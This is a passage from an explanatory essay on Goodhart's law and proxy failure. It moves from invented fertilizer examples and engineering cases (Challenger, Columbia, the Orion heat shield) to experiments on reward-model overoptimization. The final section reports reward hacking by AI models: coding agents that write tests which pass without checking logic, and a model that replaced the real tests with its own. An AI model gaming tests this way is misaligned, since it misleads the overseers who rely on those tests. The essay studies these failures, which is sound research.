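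0.4 × 0.65 + 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.80,

the same as with x off. Such exact cancellation is very unlikely to happen by chance. It would also end as soon as something changed how common the hidden factor is, which an optimizer might do.

A small intervention tests only whether the relation people plan to use holds when they intervene from current conditions. The relation fails for thin coats of dye, and a planner can act on that result without knowing what happens with thick ones.

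### Missing arrows and mixed cases

A missing arrow can also go unnoticed in a small test. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples of causal failure is a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, and ignores the effect of the windmills on the wind. Suppose that each one slows the wind across a site by a thousandth of its original speed. The power in wind goes up with the cube of its speed, so n windmills produce

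n(1 − n/1000)³

times as much as one windmill would in undisturbed wind. Ten windmills produce 9.7 times as much, almost exactly what the planner expected. The total peaks at about 105, with 250 windmills, and 500 windmills produce only 62.5. The planner's mistake was to leave out an arrow, but the results look like those of regime breakdown.

How someone raises a proxy can matter as much as how far they raise it. *Constructing Goodhart*, a blog post, discusses the old story of Soviet nail factories that were judged by the number of nails they made, and so made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. A factory can make more nails by adding machines, which does not affect their size, or by using a smaller mould, which does. In Woodward's terms, changing the mould is not an intervention on the number of nails, because it also affects their value by changing their size. If the nails are too big,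 even the smaller mould helps at first. The post argues that real factories have usually made every improvement that requires no trade-off, so making more nails means making them smaller or weaker. A trial that only added machines would have shown that more nails are worth more, but not what would happen when managers used smaller moulds. A tester should therefore raise the proxy by every method that the optimizer could use.

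Research on alcohol involves both failures. Light drinkers used to appear healthier than both heavy drinkers and non-drinkers, which suggested that alcohol was beneficial in small doses and harmful in larger ones. But many non-drinkers have a history of alcohol abuse. Mateusz reports that once researchers allow for this, there is no strong evidence that a little alcohol has any meaningful effect on health. Heavy drinking is harmful, but the apparent benefit of light drinking came from a mistaken causal structure. Mateusz lists the case as an error about the shape of a curve, although the curve was wrong at low doses because researchers had overlooked a common cause of abstinence and poor health.

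### Whether the distinction depends on the diagram

Mateusz's typology includes errors of structure (wrong arrows), errors of function (wrong forms), and errors of randomness (wrong distributions for whatever the diagram leaves unexplained). Garrabrant's causal type is an error of structure, and the extremal type is a special case of an error of function. People have to get the structure right before the functions, since a function needs a list of inputs.

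The label therefore depends on how much detail the diagram contains. In the second field, a diagram with a single arrow from dose to yield has the right structure, and the agronomists only missed the bend. A more detailed diagram has two paths from dose to yield, one through nutrition and one through stalk height and fallen stalks. Agronomists who drew only the nutrition path would have the wrong structure. Both groups would make the same prediction for 500 kg and lose the harvest.

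There is a general way to turn one error into the other. *Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts* (2025) notes that if an effect is constant over some of a cause's values, one can always define a binary variable that records whether the cause is in that flat region. For stalk height, the variable would be 0 up to 100 cm and 1 above. The arrow from height to yield is then absent when the variable is 0 and present when it is 1, so the diagram's arrows now represent the shape of the curve. Mateusz makes the related point that intervening on a variable cannot, strictly speaking, change a causal diagram, though it can seem to if the diagram omits something that an arrow's strength depends on.

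These redescriptions are the main argument for dropping the distinction. Another argument is that people apply it inconsistently. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) uses Garrabrant's types to classify the misbehaviour of AI coding agents, but its extremal and causal examples are nearly the same behaviour. In the extremal example, an agent that has to maximize test coverage writes tests that run the code without checking its logic. In the causal example, an agent that has to add tests writes ones that pass without the careful work that usually goes with testing. "Some Comments on 'Goodhart Taxonomy'" adds that some of the types are defined by statistics and one by agents with goals, which makes it hard to show that the types don't overlap or that they cover everything, though its author now thinks this may be the best anyone can do.

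The argument for keeping the distinction is that m(u) does not depend on a diagram. Once people have fixed the proxy, the goal, the starting point and the method of changing the proxy, an experiment can settle whether the first step works. Adding stalk height to the diagram does not change any plot's yield, and a point of green dye adds no grain however anyone draws the arrows. With the software agents, one could check whether the first test an agent adds catches any errors. Experiments can also address some questions about mechanisms. Rabel and colleagues point out that if two contexts share some values, a real change of mechanism will produce a disagreement at those values. If wet and dry farms respond differently to the same 80 kg, then rainfall alters the response. If they respond alike at every dose they share, a difference between their overall results may only reflect the different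 doses they used.

So the redescriptions show that we cannot distinguish regime breakdown from mistaken causal structure by which part of a diagram is wrong. Experimental results can still distinguish them, though not always cleanly, since a first step may deliver a quarter of the predicted gain. It is better to treat the two failures as parts of a total error, either of which may be zero.

### What better causal inference repairs

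Return to the original field, and suppose that the agronomists had surveyed farms that use up to 100 kg of fertilizer instead of running a trial. Because better soil goes with heavier doses, the survey gives a steeper line than the trial, y = 0.06x instead of y = 0.04x. The survey's error at any dose is then the sum of two parts:

(0.06x − 0.04x) + (0.04x − true gain).

| Dose (kg per hectare) | Gain according to the survey (tonnes) | Error from soil quality (tonnes) | Error from the straight line (tonnes) | True gain (tonnes) |
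| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 3 | 1 | −0.25 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 250 | 15 | 5 | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| 500 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 0 |

Assigning doses at random removes the error caused by soil quality at every dose. At 100 kg, this makes the prediction exactly right. At 500 kg, it lowers the predicted gain from 30 tonnes to 20, but the true gain is 0. The planning program still picks 500 kg, because both lines keep rising.

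Better causal inference completely solves the problem in the greenness case. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi conclude in *On the strength of goodhart's law* that ignoring a setting's causal structure while learning in it pulls the proxy away from the true goal. A program with a correct causal model, in which dye has no effect on yield, would stop buying dye. More data over a wider range would not have helped, because a survey of leaves from pale yellow to the darkest green could have shown the same misleading trend throughout.

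The fertilizer needs to be tested over a wider range of doses. Even a survey would probably have shown yields falling at high doses if it had included farms using 500 kg, though good soil would still have distorted the figures. A planner with a small budget should usually start with a moderate intervention on the proxy, which takes only a few plots. If the goal does not respond, no test at the extreme is needed, and if it does, the planner should spend the rest of the budget on testing higher doses.

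## Operating limits and launch decisions in engineering

Agronomists can try a higher dose of fertilizer on a few plots and lose little if the crop fails. Engineers often can't test so freely, because a failed test may destroy an aircraft and kill its crew. They have developed rules for how far a machine may go beyond past experience, and accident investigators have described in detail what happened when people ignored or misread the evidence.

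### Envelopes and safety factors

An operating envelope is the set of conditions in which engineers allow a machine to run. An airliner's envelope limits its speed, altitude, weight and how sharply the pilot may pull up. Engineers try to set these limits well inside the range of conditions in which the causal relations they tested still hold.

Engineers set limits for an airliner's structure using two loads. The limit load is the largest load they expect in service, and the aircraft must carry it without harmful permanent bending. The ultimate load is the limit load times a safety factor, usually 1.5, and the aircraft must carry it for three seconds without breaking. If a 200-tonne airliner's wings must lift up to 2.5 times its weight, the limit load is 500 tonnes and the ultimate load is 750 tonnes. In 1995, Boeing bent the wings of a 777 upwards until they broke, at 1.54 times the limit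 load. An Airbus A380 wing broke at about 1.45 times the limit load in 2006, so Airbus strengthened it.

The extra half covers unexpectedly strong gusts, weak batches of metal and calculation errors. The rule doesn't require a formula that works at the ultimate load. The steel wire with an elastic limit of 250 newtons could have a limit load of 250 newtons and an ultimate load of 375. Hooke's law is badly wrong at 375 newtons, but the rule only requires that the wire not break there, and the engineer shows this with a test instead of a prediction. A similar rule for wheat would approve a dose of 100 kg per hectare only after plots with 150 kg had done well.

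### Expanding an envelope in steps

Test pilots bring a new aircraft up to its top speed in steps, partly because of flutter, in which the passing air feeds energy into a vibration of the wing until the wing breaks. At lower speeds, vibrations die out by themselves. The crew therefore flies at a moderate speed, shakes the wing and measures the damping, which is how quickly the vibration dies out. They go faster only if the trend suggests that the next speed is safe. Suppose damping is 6% at 300 knots, 5% at 350 and 4% at 400. A straight line through these points reaches zero at 600 knots, so 450 looks safe.

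Sometimes damping falls so abruptly that earlier measurements give little warning. Crews therefore increase speed in smaller steps near the predicted limit, and engineers calculate the flutter speed separately before the flights. Engineers also have to show that a large airliner would be free of flutter at 15% above its design diving speed, which pilots should never reach.

Increasing a dose in small steps can help even when there is no warning. In the second invented wheat field, yield rises in a straight line up to 200 kg and then falls. A planner who raised the dose by 50 kg a year from 100 kg would see gains of 4, 6, 8 and 7 tonnes. The first step past the peak lowers the gain by 1 tonne, whereas jumping straight to 500 kg would lower it by 6 tonnes from the peak. But this works only if the first bad step does little damage and the damage shows up before the next step. Flutter can destroy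 a wing in seconds, so test crews watch the damping instead of waiting for the wing to fail. Harm that builds up over decades, such as nitrogen in groundwater, could go unnoticed through many steps.

### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters, which two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) traced the problem back to a 1977 test in which engineers filled a booster case with water at about 1.5 times the pressure of a firing motor. The case passed because the steel held, but the engineers also found that pressure made the joint open by up to 0.052 inches, although the design analysis had predicted that it would close. Morton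 Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, did not think this would cause significant problems and scheduled no further tests to check.

The evening before Challenger's launch, the forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest earlier launch had been in January 1985, when the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C). On that flight, gas had blown past the first ring in two joints and left jet-black soot behind it. Cold makes rubber stiffer, and the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly compared sealing the joint with cold rubber to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. The rings had to seal quickly because the joint opened as the motor ignited. Thiokol's tests suggested that the second ring could seal in the first 170 milliseconds, was less likely to do so in the next 160, and had only a slight chance after that. Boisjoly feared that the cold would slow the first ring and "put us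 in another regime".

Thiokol's engineers recommended not launching below 53°F. According to the commission, NASA managers objected strongly, and someone pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer for about half an hour, then reversed the recommendation. They normally had to show that a launch was safe, but Robert Lund, the company's vice president for engineering, later explained that this time they had felt they had to show that it would fail: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work."

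Nobody could have proved from the flight record that a colder launch was safe or that it was dangerous, because the record contained no launch below 53°F. When the data leave a question open, the decision depends on which side has to prove its case. Requiring proof of danger made the launch easier to approve when people knew less about the effects of cold.

### The flights that managers left out

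The flight record did contain strong evidence that temperature mattered, but the managers looked at only part of it. They compared the temperatures of the seven flights on which heat or gas had affected the O-rings. These ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. The commission added the flights without damage:

| O-ring temperature | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
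| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300. A University of Waterloo teaching note uses the case to show how people can misjudge a trend when they see only some of the data.

The table shows that cold made damage more likely, but not what would happen at 26°F. Damage also wasn't the same as disaster, since all four of the cold flights had landed safely. In 1989, the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley estimated the risk from the 23 earlier launches whose boosters NASA had recovered. Each flight had six main O-rings in the joints of the type that failed. If p is the chance of damage to any one of these rings at a temperature of t °F, their fitted curve is

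log(p/(1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156t.

The expected number of damaged rings is 6p. The 90% intervals below use the usual approximation for this kind of curve.

| Temperature (°F) | Expected damaged rings, out of 6 | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70 | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| 53 | 1.6 | 0.7 to 3.0 |
| 31 | 4.9 | 1.4 to 5.9 |

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13%, assuming a launch temperature of 31°F. Waiting until it was 60°F would have lowered their estimate to at least 2%. To allow for uncertainty in the 31°F estimate, they also calculated a distribution for the risk, which had an average of at least 16%.

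These figures assume that the same curve continues 22°F below the coldest earlier launch, although the earlier launches spanned only 28°F. The interval in the last row allows for error in the two fitted numbers but not in the shape of the curve. If the rubber became too stiff to seal below some temperature, the risk could have been far higher than 13%. NASA did not need a precise figure to decide, because even a much smaller chance of killing the crew was reason enough to wait for a warmer day.

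### A "safety factor of three"

Before the Challenger accident, managers had treated the damage to the O-rings as evidence of how much margin remained. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at NASA, told the commission that a ring could lose 0.125 inches to erosion and still seal. The worst erosion in a joint of the type that later failed was 0.053 inches, and Mulloy called the margin "a factor of two and a half". Earlier reviews had relied on a much smaller margin of about 5%, based on a predicted maximum erosion of 0.090 inches and a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed.

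The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, objected to a similar claim. Erosion on the cold flight of January 1985 had reached a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, engineers had to cut a ring to a depth of one full radius before it failed, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared the ring to a bridge meant to carry its expected load without cracking. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under that load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it still stands, because the design has already failed. The O-rings were not supposed to erode, so Feynman concluded that erosion "was not something from which safety can be inferred."

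A safety factor allows for unknown loads and flaws in a structure that otherwise works as its designers expected. Unexpected erosion showed that the designers did not understand the joint, so they had no basis for ruling out erosion three times as deep on the next flight. Their formula assumed that erosion grew with the 0.58 power of the heat. But they had chosen that power to fit data on a similar material, and some points were twice as high as the curve and others half as high.

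Erosion varied from flight to flight and from joint to joint. If a thousand flights had all produced erosion between 0.04 and 0.06 inches, it would have been reasonable to take comfort from a laboratory limit of 0.125, even without a full explanation. In April 1985, however, an O-ring in a booster's nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches, although the latest analysis had predicted at most 0.070. This was a different type of joint, but the loss was well over twice the prediction and exceeded the 0.125 inches in Mulloy's margin.

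Feynman found that rules for the shuttle's main engines had weakened in a similar way. The original rule seems to have been that two sample engines must each run for twice the time that engineers wanted to certify. NASA later applied this rule to separate parts. Inspectors then found cracks in the blades of a fuel pump turbine after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA set the blades' limit at 1,375 seconds. Two other turbines that had run for at least 3,800 seconds had 17 cracked blades between them, but supporters of the limit called it cautious because a third had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, and half of that is 1,900. Some later tests found cracks after 1,150 seconds. Halving that figure, in keeping with the original rule, would have given a limit of 575 seconds.

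Certification is a proxy for safety. Each change to the rule made it easier for an engine to pass but did not make the engine safer. This could happen without cheating, because managers who needed engines for the next flight had a reason to accept whichever interpretation of the evidence let them continue.

### Crater and the loss of Columbia

Engineers can use a computer model in place of a test they can't perform, but the model also has a tested range. William Oberkampf, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, and colleagues distinguish between a model's validation domain, the conditions in which people have compared its output with experiments, and its application domain, the conditions in which they want to use it. The application domain may lie inside the validation domain, partly overlap it or lie entirely outside it. The further outside it lies, the more the prediction depends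 on whether the model has the right physics, because error can grow with distance from the data.

Oberkampf and colleagues recommend testing models at several levels, from single physical processes up to the complete system. As in the greenhouse example, engineers can then test parts at extremes they could never create for the whole machine, but they can't test how the parts interact at those extremes.

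Engineers assessing damage to the space shuttle Columbia used a model far outside the conditions it had been validated for. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and hit the front edge of the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day and had about two weeks to judge the damage while the crew was in orbit. One of their tools was Crater, a formula for how deeply debris would penetrate the shuttle's heat-shielding tiles. Its developers had fitted it to test data, and NASA normally used it for small debris such as ice.

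The tests behind Crater covered pieces of up to 3 cubic inches. The engineers estimated the foam's volume at 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times as large. For debris of a given shape, material and speed, Crater's predicted depth is proportional to the width of the piece. A piece with 400 times the volume is about 7.4 times as wide, so Crater predicts a pit about 7.4 times as deep, but nobody had checked whether real tiles behave that way.

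In some scenarios, Crater predicted a pit deeper than the tile was thick, which would have exposed the shuttle's aluminium skin. The engineers discounted this result because Crater had predicted too much damage in earlier tests with small pieces and did not account for a dense, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. They noted on one slide that the flight condition was far outside the test data, but wrote in its title that the data indicated "conservatism". Mission managers concluded that the foam did not threaten the flight.

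The engineers were right that Crater's predictions were conservative for small pieces, but that finding also came from within the range where Crater had been validated. They used it to correct a prediction far outside that range, where they had no evidence that Crater would still be conservative. The prediction should at least have prompted them to look for other evidence, such as photographs of the wing in orbit, which some of them had requested and managers had declined to pursue.

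Crater also dealt with tiles, whereas the front edge of the wing is made of reinforced carbon panels. The engineers had another model for those panels, based on tests with ice. It predicted that ice would break through if it struck at more than 15 degrees. Foam is less dense than ice, so they judged that foam could strike at up to 21 degrees without breaking through.

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on 1 February 2003, 16 minutes before it was due to land, after hot air entered through a hole in the wing. All seven astronauts died. That summer, investigators used a gas gun to fire a block of foam weighing about 1.7 pounds at a panel from another shuttle, at roughly 530 miles per hour, and it made a hole about 16 inches across. An earlier shot had only cracked a neighbouring type of panel, so even a test close to the real conditions could have misled the investigators if they had stopped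 there.

After the Columbia accident, NASA wrote a standard for models and simulations, first issued in 2008. It requires engineers to record the limits within which a model is known to work and to rate how credible its results are, partly by how well experiments have validated it. If someone uses a model outside its limits, the people making the decision must receive an explicit warning. The standard still allows such use, and a ban would be impractical because engineers sometimes have to decide about conditions that nobody has tested. With a warning on Crater's output, managers would have known that the result was unreliable, but they would still have needed a rule for what to do next. If they had followed Thiokol's original position before the Challenger launch, they would have treated the wing as damaged until someone could show that it was safe.

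### The Orion heat shield

NASA faced a similar decision before Artemis II, the 2026 mission that took four astronauts around the Moon in the Orion capsule. The uncrewed Artemis I flight had returned to Earth in December 2022 with unexpected damage to its heat shield. The shield is made of Avcoat, a material that chars and slowly wears away as it absorbs heat. According to Spaceflight Now's *NASA confident Artemis 2 heat shield will protect crew during re-entry*, NASA's inspector general reported more than 100 places where charred material had cracked and broken off in pieces. The capsule landed safely, and officials said a crew would have been unharmed.

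By Feynman's argument, the safe landing was weak evidence that the next flight would be safe, because the shield had not behaved as its designers expected. NASA investigated the cause for about two years. The shield's Avcoat material gives off gas when heated, and the gas has to escape through the charred layer. Artemis I made a "skip" entry, in which it dipped into the atmosphere, rose and then descended again. The Space Review explains that, during the skip, the shield stayed hot enough to produce gas but did not char enough to release it, so pressure built up inside the shield and cracked it. This explanation fitted the engineers' observation that more permeable areas of the shield had lost less material.

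National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* reports that Artemis II already had its heat shield, which was even less permeable than the one on Artemis I. Replacing it would have caused a long delay. In December 2024, NASA decided to keep the shield and change the capsule's reentry path. The capsule would travel at most 1,775 nautical miles between entering the atmosphere and the end of severe heating, which limited the skip. *Artemisa II* (Marín, 2026) reports that NASA planned to cut the time at high temperatures from 20 minutes to 13, although the capsule would have to shed the same total energy. Officials told SpaceNews that ground tests indicated any cracks would no longer cause material to break off. They also acknowledged that the schedule had influenced when they decided, since each day without a decision delayed the mission by a day.

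Former astronaut Charles Camarda objected that NASA should first have flown the new path without a crew, according to Scientific American. Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, served on the independent team that reviewed the investigation. In an interview reported by KEYT, he called the heat shield "deviant" and said NASA would not have chosen it for its astronauts, but he also said that NASA understood the problem.

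The capsule landed safely on 10 April 2026. EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026) reports nine spots where charred material had broken off, compared with 103 on Artemis I. Soon after the flight, NASA reported that its first inspections had found damage that matched the ground tests. NASA (2026) later concluded that the shield had performed as expected.

The safe landing alone is weak evidence that the decision was sound. A flight with a 5% chance of losing the crew would still succeed 95% of the time, and the shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger was lost. The number of damaged spots is better evidence, because NASA's explanation implied that a shorter skip would greatly reduce the damage. If the cracks had a cause that the new path didn't change, the count would probably have stayed near 100. But one flight can't show how the shield would perform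 on other paths, and NASA plans to use more permeable Avcoat from Artemis III on.

NASA's reasoning before Artemis II was better than before Challenger in one important way. In 1986, managers used a measured limit for damaged O-rings to justify a launch in colder conditions. In 2024, engineers identified how the heat shield had been damaged and changed the flight path to move away from the conditions that caused the damage. Nobody had flown that shield on the new path, so some conditions remained untested. But the engineers had an explanation for the damage as well as a trend, and had tested parts of that explanation on the ground. Camarda's objection still has force, because an uncrewed flight would have tested the shield and path together without risking lives.

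### When something searches for the weak point

Cold weather, falling foam and trapped gas can all kill, but they aren't directed at a machine's weaknesses. A safety factor of 1.5 on a wing is enough in practice because gusts stay within limits that engineers have measured over decades, and because they are no more likely to come when the wing is weakest. An optimizer may push a system outside the measured range, and may be more likely to reach the conditions where the system is weakest.

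A safety factor set for steady loads may not protect a structure from vibration. Suppose a footbridge can bear three times the steady sideways push that its designers expect. If someone pushes in time with the bridge's natural swing, each push adds to the last. The swing grows until it is 1/(2ζ) times as large as the movement from a steady push of the same strength, where ζ is the damping ratio. For a lightly damped bridge with ζ = 0.01, that is 50 times, so a rhythmic push only 6% as strong as the expected steady push would use up the whole safety factor. Armies have told soldiers to break step on bridges since a suspension bridge in Broughton, England, collapsed under marching troops in 1831. Wind and crowds only sometimes match a bridge's natural rhythm, but a search for the greatest movement from a given force would find it every time.

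The safety factor in this example limits how strong the push may be but not how someone applies it. A limit on a proxy has the same weakness. If fertilizer that made leaves 15 points greener still raised yield, a limit of 10 points would have a safety factor of 1.5, but someone could still dye the leaves 10 points greener without raising yield.

Optimization can also remove safety that the rules never required. For example, a machine might have 100 parts, each of which must have a safety factor of at least 1.5. Suppose a part with a factor of exactly 1.5 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in service, while a part with a factor of 2 practically never fails. In an ordinary design, perhaps 5 parts are at the minimum and the rest are stronger because standard sizes were larger than needed. The chance that some part fails is then about 1 in 2,000. A program that minimizes weight will trim every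 part to 1.5, which raises the chance to about 1 in 100. Both designs satisfy the rule, but the safety record of the first is a poor guide to the safety of the second.

Engineers can handle some of this by controlling the load. The flight computers on Airbus airliners normally prevent the pilot from pulling up hard enough to exceed the limit load, so the safety factor doesn't have to allow for every possible command. A firm ceiling of 100 kg would do the same for the planning program, and a successful trial at 150 kg would then provide a useful margin against faulty spreaders or unusual soils. This requires the designers to know which quantity to limit. In the wheat field it is the dose, but when an optimizer has many ways to raise its proxy, there may be no single quantity to limit.

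Engineering practices that don't depend on knowing the load are easier to apply to proxies. When designers of a proxy look for a trend, they can include the cases in which nothing went wrong, which the managers failed to do before the Challenger launch. They can treat an unexpected result inside the tested range as a sign that they have misunderstood the system, even if the goal has not yet suffered. They can also require anyone who wants to leave the tested range to show that doing so is safe.

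## Experiments with AI systems trained on proxy rewards

Unlike engineers testing a crewed spacecraft, AI researchers can optimize a proxy until it fails and measure the goal at every step, because a bad answer from a language model in a laboratory harms nobody. In many of these experiments, the proxy is a reward model. To make one, developers show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a neural network to give that answer the higher score. The network can then score answers that nobody has compared.

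Best-of-N selection is the simplest way to optimize against a reward model. A language model writes N answers to a prompt, and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Raising N widens the search, but every answer still comes from the original model. Reinforcement learning instead gradually changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more common. The trained model can produce answers that the original would almost never have written.

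### Overoptimization against a gold reward

Plotting how the goal responds to optimization takes many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. They treated the scores of this "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), as the goal V. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels, and optimized against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell, a pattern researchers call overoptimization.

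They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the answers have the same distribution as the original model's and grows as the two distributions move apart. For best-of-N selection it is log N − (N − 1)/N. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score is close to

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-N selection,

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

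where α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. The first formula has the same form as the true response to fertilizer in the original wheat field. It peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. Since d grows very slowly with N, the fall can take an enormous search. If the gold score peaked at N = 150, it would return to its starting level at about N = 26 million.

Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that train a language model on human preferences without a separate reward model.

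### Scoring programs and running them

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) used tiny computer programs, whose true quality can be measured by running them. Each task had a hidden program of four simple steps, such as "add 1" or "square". A candidate program's true reward was the share of eight test cases on which it matched the hidden program. The proxy was a learned verifier, a simple statistical model that predicted this reward from the candidate's steps without running the program.

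Candidates picked at random scored 0.08 on average. Running all N candidates and keeping the best raised the score to 0.83 at N = 2,048. When the learned verifier picked the candidate, the true reward peaked near N = 512 and fell to 0.10 at N = 2,048, while the predicted reward kept rising.

Reddy M and Karmakar then wrote down their predictions and repeated the experiment with about 10 billion possible programs instead of about 46,000. They expected the simple verifier to collapse again, but the true reward of its picks levelled off, at 0.19 for N = 256 and 0.18 for N = 4,096. A stronger verifier's picks were still improving at N = 4,096, where they scored 0.36, and nobody knows whether that score would fall at larger N. The planned test for a decline was faulty because it compared the last point on each task's curve with the highest of 13 noisy points, which will usually be higher even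 if the true curve never falls.

They also used reinforcement learning to train a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to write short Python programs. Four runs differed only in the source of the reward. In two of these runs, they refitted the reward model every 25 steps, using new labels for a tenth of the recent programs.

| Source of reward | Final proxy reward | Highest true reward | Final true reward |
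| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed reward model | 0.615 | 0.617 | 0.063 |
| Reward model refitted to an AI judge's labels | 0.530 | 0.635 | 0.288 |
| Reward model refitted to test results | 0.528 | 0.665 | 0.397 |
| Test results themselves | 0.460 | 0.687 | 0.460 |

With the fixed reward model, the language model ended up writing useless fragments of about 17 tokens (words or pieces of words). But the true reward also fell by a third in the last run, which had no proxy to exploit, so part of the drop in every row must have another cause. One possibility is luck, since the highest of many noisy averages is likely to be high partly by chance. The final column is a better comparison than the drop, though it comes from only one run of each kind.

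Refitting helped, but the reward model's error on freshly tested programs gave almost no indication of when the gap between proxy and true reward was large. Reddy M and Karmakar had predicted a rank correlation of at least 0.5 between the error and the gap, but it was 0.06.

### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on yes-or-no legal questions. The proxy reward was a hand-written formula that counted citations, legal jargon and words, and ignored whether the answer was right. Over about 15,000 scored responses, the proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. Accuracy on 320 new questions fell from 50% to 7.2%.

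The true reward stayed flat despite this collapse because Sahoo and Shenk scored a right answer as 1, a wrong answer as −1 and no answer as 0. Before training, the model got 50% of the questions right and 40% wrong, for an average of 0.10, only slightly better than the 0 it would have scored by answering none. After training, it got 7.2% right and 3.7% wrong, for an average of 0.035.

The model had mostly stopped giving answers. The prompt asked for "Yes" or "No" on the last line, and responses were limited to 256 tokens. The formula rewarded greater length up to about 308 words, more than would fit, so responses grew until they hit the limit. The model may have learned to avoid committing to an answer, or the limit may have cut off the last line. Sahoo and Shenk note that testing the trained model with a higher limit would show which explanation is correct.

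### Different curves from similar methods

Training image generators with the same method can have different effects depending on the proxy reward. In *MEND* (2026), training on PickScore, a score of human preference, kept raising that score while gains on other measures flattened. Training on another preference score, HPSv2.1, eventually raised that score while lowering the score from its successor, HPSv3. Training on a predictor of how attractive an image is raised the prediction from 5.2 to 9.7, while every other measure fell sharply. Those other measures are also proxies, so their agreement is only indirect evidence of what people would think of the images.

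Optimizing an imperfect proxy doesn't necessarily make the true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. This proxy still ranks the answers perfectly, so best-of-N selection works as well as it would with the true reward. Other proxies can make the true reward fall immediately, or fall and then recover.

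### Predicting the turning point

Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, then tested it up to N = 60,000, and it predicted the gold scores well. This was a real prediction beyond the data, but d, the variable in the formula, increased by only about 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2. By comparison, the planning program for wheat went five times beyond its data. Fitting α and β also requires gold scores. A developer without a gold model would have only proxy scores, and Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for those.

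Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the peak gold score depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and selected from up to 8,192 answers. The peak gold score grew roughly as √(log M), though log M fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxies.

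They also prove a limit in a simplified model where the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed. If the KL divergence is at most K, the average gain cannot exceed

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, more optimization cannot raise the limit. More data raises it very slowly: with p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 adds only 37%. This tells developers roughly where gains run out, but not whether they will reverse. The proxy that Aouad and colleagues use to show that the limit is nearly attainable is the best estimate of the true reward given the data, and maximizing that estimate never lowers the expected true reward.

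*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) predicts a different turning point, the training step at which at least half of a language model's answers are hacks, meaning programs that earn their reward through a flaw in the tests. In one set of problems, for example, the model could replace the real tests with a test function it wrote itself. The share of hacks before training predicted this step poorly, since some models that hacked more at first took longer to reach it.

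Deng and colleagues' simulator tracks how likely each problem is to produce a correct program, a hack or something else, and learns how rewarding one answer changes those chances for all the problems. They fitted it to ten training runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then predicted the results of eight training plans for a model with 4 billion. Its predictions of the turning point were typically off by 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of the same plan, since repeated runs can differ a lot by chance. They also used the simulator to choose the order of training problems, and training in those orders lasted nearly twice as long before hacks took over.

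The small-model runs used the same problems and the same flaw, and a detector could already recognize the hacks. This is like using trials on several farms to predict the dose at which stalks will fall over on another farm. Those trials cannot be used to predict a kind of damage that none of them produced.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a limit on optimization. The predictions above show that this claim is too strong if it covers every proxy, but Maier and colleagues are mainly concerned with cases where nobody has described the gap between proxy and goal mathematically. Gao and colleagues could measure the gold score, and Deng and colleagues could count hacks. A developer whose goal is good advice over many years can do neither, so the argument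 is much stronger in that case, though it doesn't show that the breaking point is close.

### Regime breakdown or a bad link from the start

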